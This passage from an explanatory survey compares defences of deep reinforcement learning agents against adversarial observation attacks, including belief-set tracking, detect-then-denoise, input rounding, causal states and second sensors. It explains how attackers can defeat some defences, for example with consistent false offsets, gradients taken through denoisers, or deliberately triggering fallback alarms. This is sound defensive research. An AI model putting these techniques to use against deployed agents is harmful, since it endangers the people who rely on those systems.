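| Agent | No attack | PGD | MinBest | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 156.5 | −53 | 98.2 | −35.9 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | −100 | −100 | −67.8 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −63.2 | −63.2 | −63.2 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 176 | 114 | 177.2 |

Under PGD, SA-DQN wandered for all 100 permitted steps, losing a point on each, and scored −100. SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN played badly even without an attack, so the ordinary DQN is a more useful comparison for BP-DQN. BP-DQN beats it by more than 200 points under PGD and PA-AD. Under MinBest, their scores are too close to show which is better, because both have standard deviations above 100 points over only ten games.

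Both parts of BP-DQN contribute here. Under PGD, the full BP-DQN scored 176, compared with −71 for choosing by the worst case without a history and 45.7 for an ordinary DQN acting on a single predicted state. But in Pong, a purifier alone did almost as well as the full DP-DQN.

Clean training matters more for BP-DQN than it did for DP-DQN in Freeway. When Sun and Zheng trained the policy on a map already under attack, it scored 13.1 under PA-AD at 0.5, compared with 177.2 after clean training, and the scores varied widely between games.

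### How a consistent lie gets past a belief set

The belief set shrinks when the received positions disagree with each other, but an attacker can prevent this by adding the same offset each time. Suppose the agent is at 3.6 and receives 4.1, so it considers positions from 3.6 to 4.6. It then moves right by 0.5 to 4.1, and the attacker again adds 0.5 and sends 4.6. The agent shifts its old range to between 4.1 and 5.1, and the new observation allows exactly the same range. The agent rules out nothing, and this continues while the attacker repeats the offset over open floor. A wall can help the agent rule out positions if it stops the agent when the false position has no wall beside it.

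The exact set still contains the true position at its edge, so the worst-case rule takes it into account. The 30 approximate candidates may not include it. The network that generates them was trained on games in which both the agent and the attacker acted randomly, and a random attacker rarely produces a series of false frames that are consistent with one another. BP-DQN's training attack doesn't prepare the policy for such a series either, because it targets the Q-network's preferred action and ignores the belief.

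An attacker who exceeds the budget can remove the true state from the set, but the exact update can expose the attack by leaving the set empty. For example, if the agent expects to be between 4.0 and 4.7 and receives 5.5, which allows only positions from 5.0 to 6.0, the two ranges don't overlap. An empty set means that the agent's assumptions about the attacker or the environment are wrong, so it works as an alarm. To avoid triggering the alarm, the attacker has to move the false position gradually.

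### Belief tracking with images

Sun and Zheng did not use BP-DQN for Atari games because tracking beliefs over 84 × 84 frames takes too much computation. They also thought history would add little against pixel attacks, but saw combining it with purification as a defence against attacks that change the content of the image, such as SHIFT.

DMBP already combines a diffusion model with a history, but it reduces its samples to one average and its history covers only four steps. A fuller combination would keep several candidate frames and predict what follows each one with a world model, which predicts the next frame from earlier frames and actions. SHIFT's generator builds on a diffusion world model for Atari games, and a defender could use a similar one. The defender would discard predictions that don't fit the received frame and simulate the agent's options from those that remain. The agent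 would then choose the plan whose worst simulated outcome is best. This is only a design sketch, and neither SHIFT's nor BP-DQN's experiments measure how well it would work.

The main gain would be a memory for objects that have disappeared. Suppose the agent has just seen a pedestrian on a crossing and now receives an empty one. Let the chance that the pedestrian really left between two frames be 1%, and let the chance that an attacker is erasing pedestrians also be 1%. The probability that the pedestrian is still there is then

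$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01} \approx 0.50.$$

That is enough reason to brake, even though the agent assigns a low probability to an attack. An ordinary purifier in effect assigns it zero probability and outputs an image of the empty crossing.

The calculation works only if the agent has seen the pedestrian at least once. If the false sequence began before the pedestrian came into view, every candidate would show an empty crossing. Computing time is another obstacle. At SHIFT's speed of about 0.2 seconds per frame, processing 30 candidates one after another would take up to six seconds.

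### Cleaning only what looks wrong

A purifier that runs on every frame can lower the score when there is no attack, as DP-DQN's does in Freeway. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues avoided most of this drop in score in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) by repairing an observation only after a detector had flagged it.

The detector is a recurrent autoencoder that learns what normal sequences of observations look like. It flags an observation if any single value differs too much from the autoencoder's reconstruction. A second autoencoder, trained on pairs of clean and attacked observations, supplies a replacement. The attacked observations came from altered recordings, so collecting training data did not require making a robot fall. The original policy stayed unchanged.

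The method was tested on five simulated robots whose observations contain between 11 and 376 numbers, with two trained policies for each robot. Without an attack, the defended policies kept between 91% and 100% of their original reward. The detector was right on at least 95% of clean steps and missed at most 8% of attacked ones. One policy for the hopper robot earned a reward of 3,607 without an attack, 267 under an attack learned with reinforcement learning, and 2,814 under the same attack with the defence, whose repair network had not been trained on that attack.

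Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about both networks. The agent's reward ranged from 28% lower to 63% higher than under attackers without this knowledge, and it rose in 23 of the 40 combinations of policy and attack. An attacker who knows more can always reuse the old attack, so a higher reward means the new attack was badly optimised. The researchers attribute this to the networks' randomness and to the difficulty of misleading the detector and the policy at once. As with DiffPure's early scores, better attacks might lower these results considerably.

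Applied to images, the same design could leave clean frames unchanged and save the time needed to purify them. It would be weak against SHIFT-I, as detectors usually are, because the attack's frames form a normal-looking sequence. If the detector missed those frames, the purifier wouldn't run on them.

### Giving the policy less detail

Rounding the input is a much simpler way to remove small changes. Suppose the agent rounds every grey level to the nearest multiple of 40. Pong's white bar has a value of 236, which rounds to 240. An attack of 15/255 can only move it to a value between 221 and 251, which also rounds to 240, so rounding removes the change. But a pixel with a true value of 225, which would normally round to 240, can drop to 210 and round to 200. Rounding then turns a change of 15 levels into one of 40. It works best when the true values lie far from the rounding boundaries.

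Luu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning*, tested two versions on simulated robots. Bit-depth reduction rounds each number separately, as in the example. Vector quantisation replaces the whole list of numbers with the nearest entry in a codebook of typical states. The codebooks had between 100,000 and 500,000 entries. In both cases the policy trains on the rounded input from the start. The table gives average returns without an attack and under their version of PA-AD, which didn't take the rounding into account.

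| Robot | Policy input | No attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Original | 6,859 | −962 |
| Ant | Each number rounded | 6,543 | 899 |
| Ant | Codebook | 4,785 | 4,569 |
| Hopper | Original | 3,476 | 1,028 |
| Hopper | Each number rounded | 3,516 | 1,774 |
| Hopper | Codebook | 3,253 | 2,997 |
| Walker2d | Original | 6,242 | 1,782 |
| Walker2d | Each number rounded | 6,266 | 5,968 |
| Walker2d | Codebook | 5,455 | 5,211 |

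The codebook makes the four-legged ant almost immune to the attack but lowers its normal return by 30%. For walker2d, simple rounding protects better than the codebook and doesn't lower the normal return.

When the attacker knew about the defence, the codebook's average improvement over an unprotected policy fell from 55% to 50%, and simple rounding's fell from 31% to 20%. Two autoencoder denoisers in the same study lost nearly all their benefit because the attacker could calculate gradients through them. Purifiers may be vulnerable in the same way, since they are also neural networks. Rounding has no useful gradient, so gradient-based attacks must approximate one, and part of rounding's apparent strength may be gradient masking.

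A different way to reduce detail is to keep only what affects the outcome. Li, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation*, combine a diffusion denoiser with a learned summary of each observation, which they call a causal state. A summary $\hat{s}_t$ qualifies if it predicts the next reward and the next true state as well as the full observation $o_t$ does, whatever the agent does next:

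$$P(r_{t+1} \mid \hat{s}_t, a_t) = P(r_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t), \qquad P(s_{t+1} \mid \hat{s}_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t).$$

The denoiser treats the observation as already somewhat noisy, so it adds less noise than it removes. DP-DQN's purifier similarly starts directly from the received frame. On six simulated robot tasks with noisy and incomplete observations, the method's returns were at least 14.18% higher than those of every method Li and colleagues compared it with.

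The noise in their model is random and independent from step to step, so the result is not evidence about attackers. In a game, such a summary could leave out decoration that an attacker might use to confuse the policy, but it would have to keep the ball, and a false ball looks just as relevant as a real one. Rounding has the same limit, since it doesn't correct the position of a misplaced ball.

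### Second sensors and safe actions

A second sensor can supply information that the false frame lacks. In the earlier argument, an attacker sent the same frame $C$ whether the right action was "up" or "down", and no defence could score above 0.5. If the agent also has a sensor that the attacker can't influence, and it identifies the right action 90% of the time, the agent can score 0.9 by following it, whatever the frame shows. A majority vote over three independent readings raises the score to 0.97. Errors in real sensors often persist from one reading to the next, so the actual gain from repeated readings would be smaller.

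The policy has to use the extra sensor properly. The TurtleBot3 in the previous section had a trustworthy laser scanner, but its tampered policy still responded to the printed patches. A separate check that compares the two sensors and can overrule the policy would be harder to corrupt in this way.

Ordinary data security can also stop some attacks before any image processing. If the camera numbers each frame and signs it cryptographically, the computer can reject frames altered or replayed in transit. This would block an attacker positioned between the camera and the policy, as in SHIFT, but not one who controls the camera itself or places an object in front of it.

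Once a check raises an alarm, the agent needs a safe fallback. In Freeway, always moving forward earns about 21.6 points, which allows a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose DP-DQN switches to this behaviour for the rest of the game after an early alarm, and the alarm goes off in half of the games under SHIFT-I and in 5% of clean games. Its average score would rise from 10.6 to 16.1 under SHIFT-I and fall from 28.8 to 28.4 in clean games. Under SHIFT-O, the switch would make almost no difference because DP-DQN already scores 21.8.

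Few tasks have such a convenient fallback. An agent that ignores the ball loses at Pong, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new danger. An attacker may also set off the alarm on purpose, for example by adding obvious pixel noise to every frame, and keep the agent in its fallback for as long as the attack lasts. A fallback should therefore be judged by how well it works when the agent has to rely on it for a long time. A car, for example, could slow down gradually and pull over using its other sensors.
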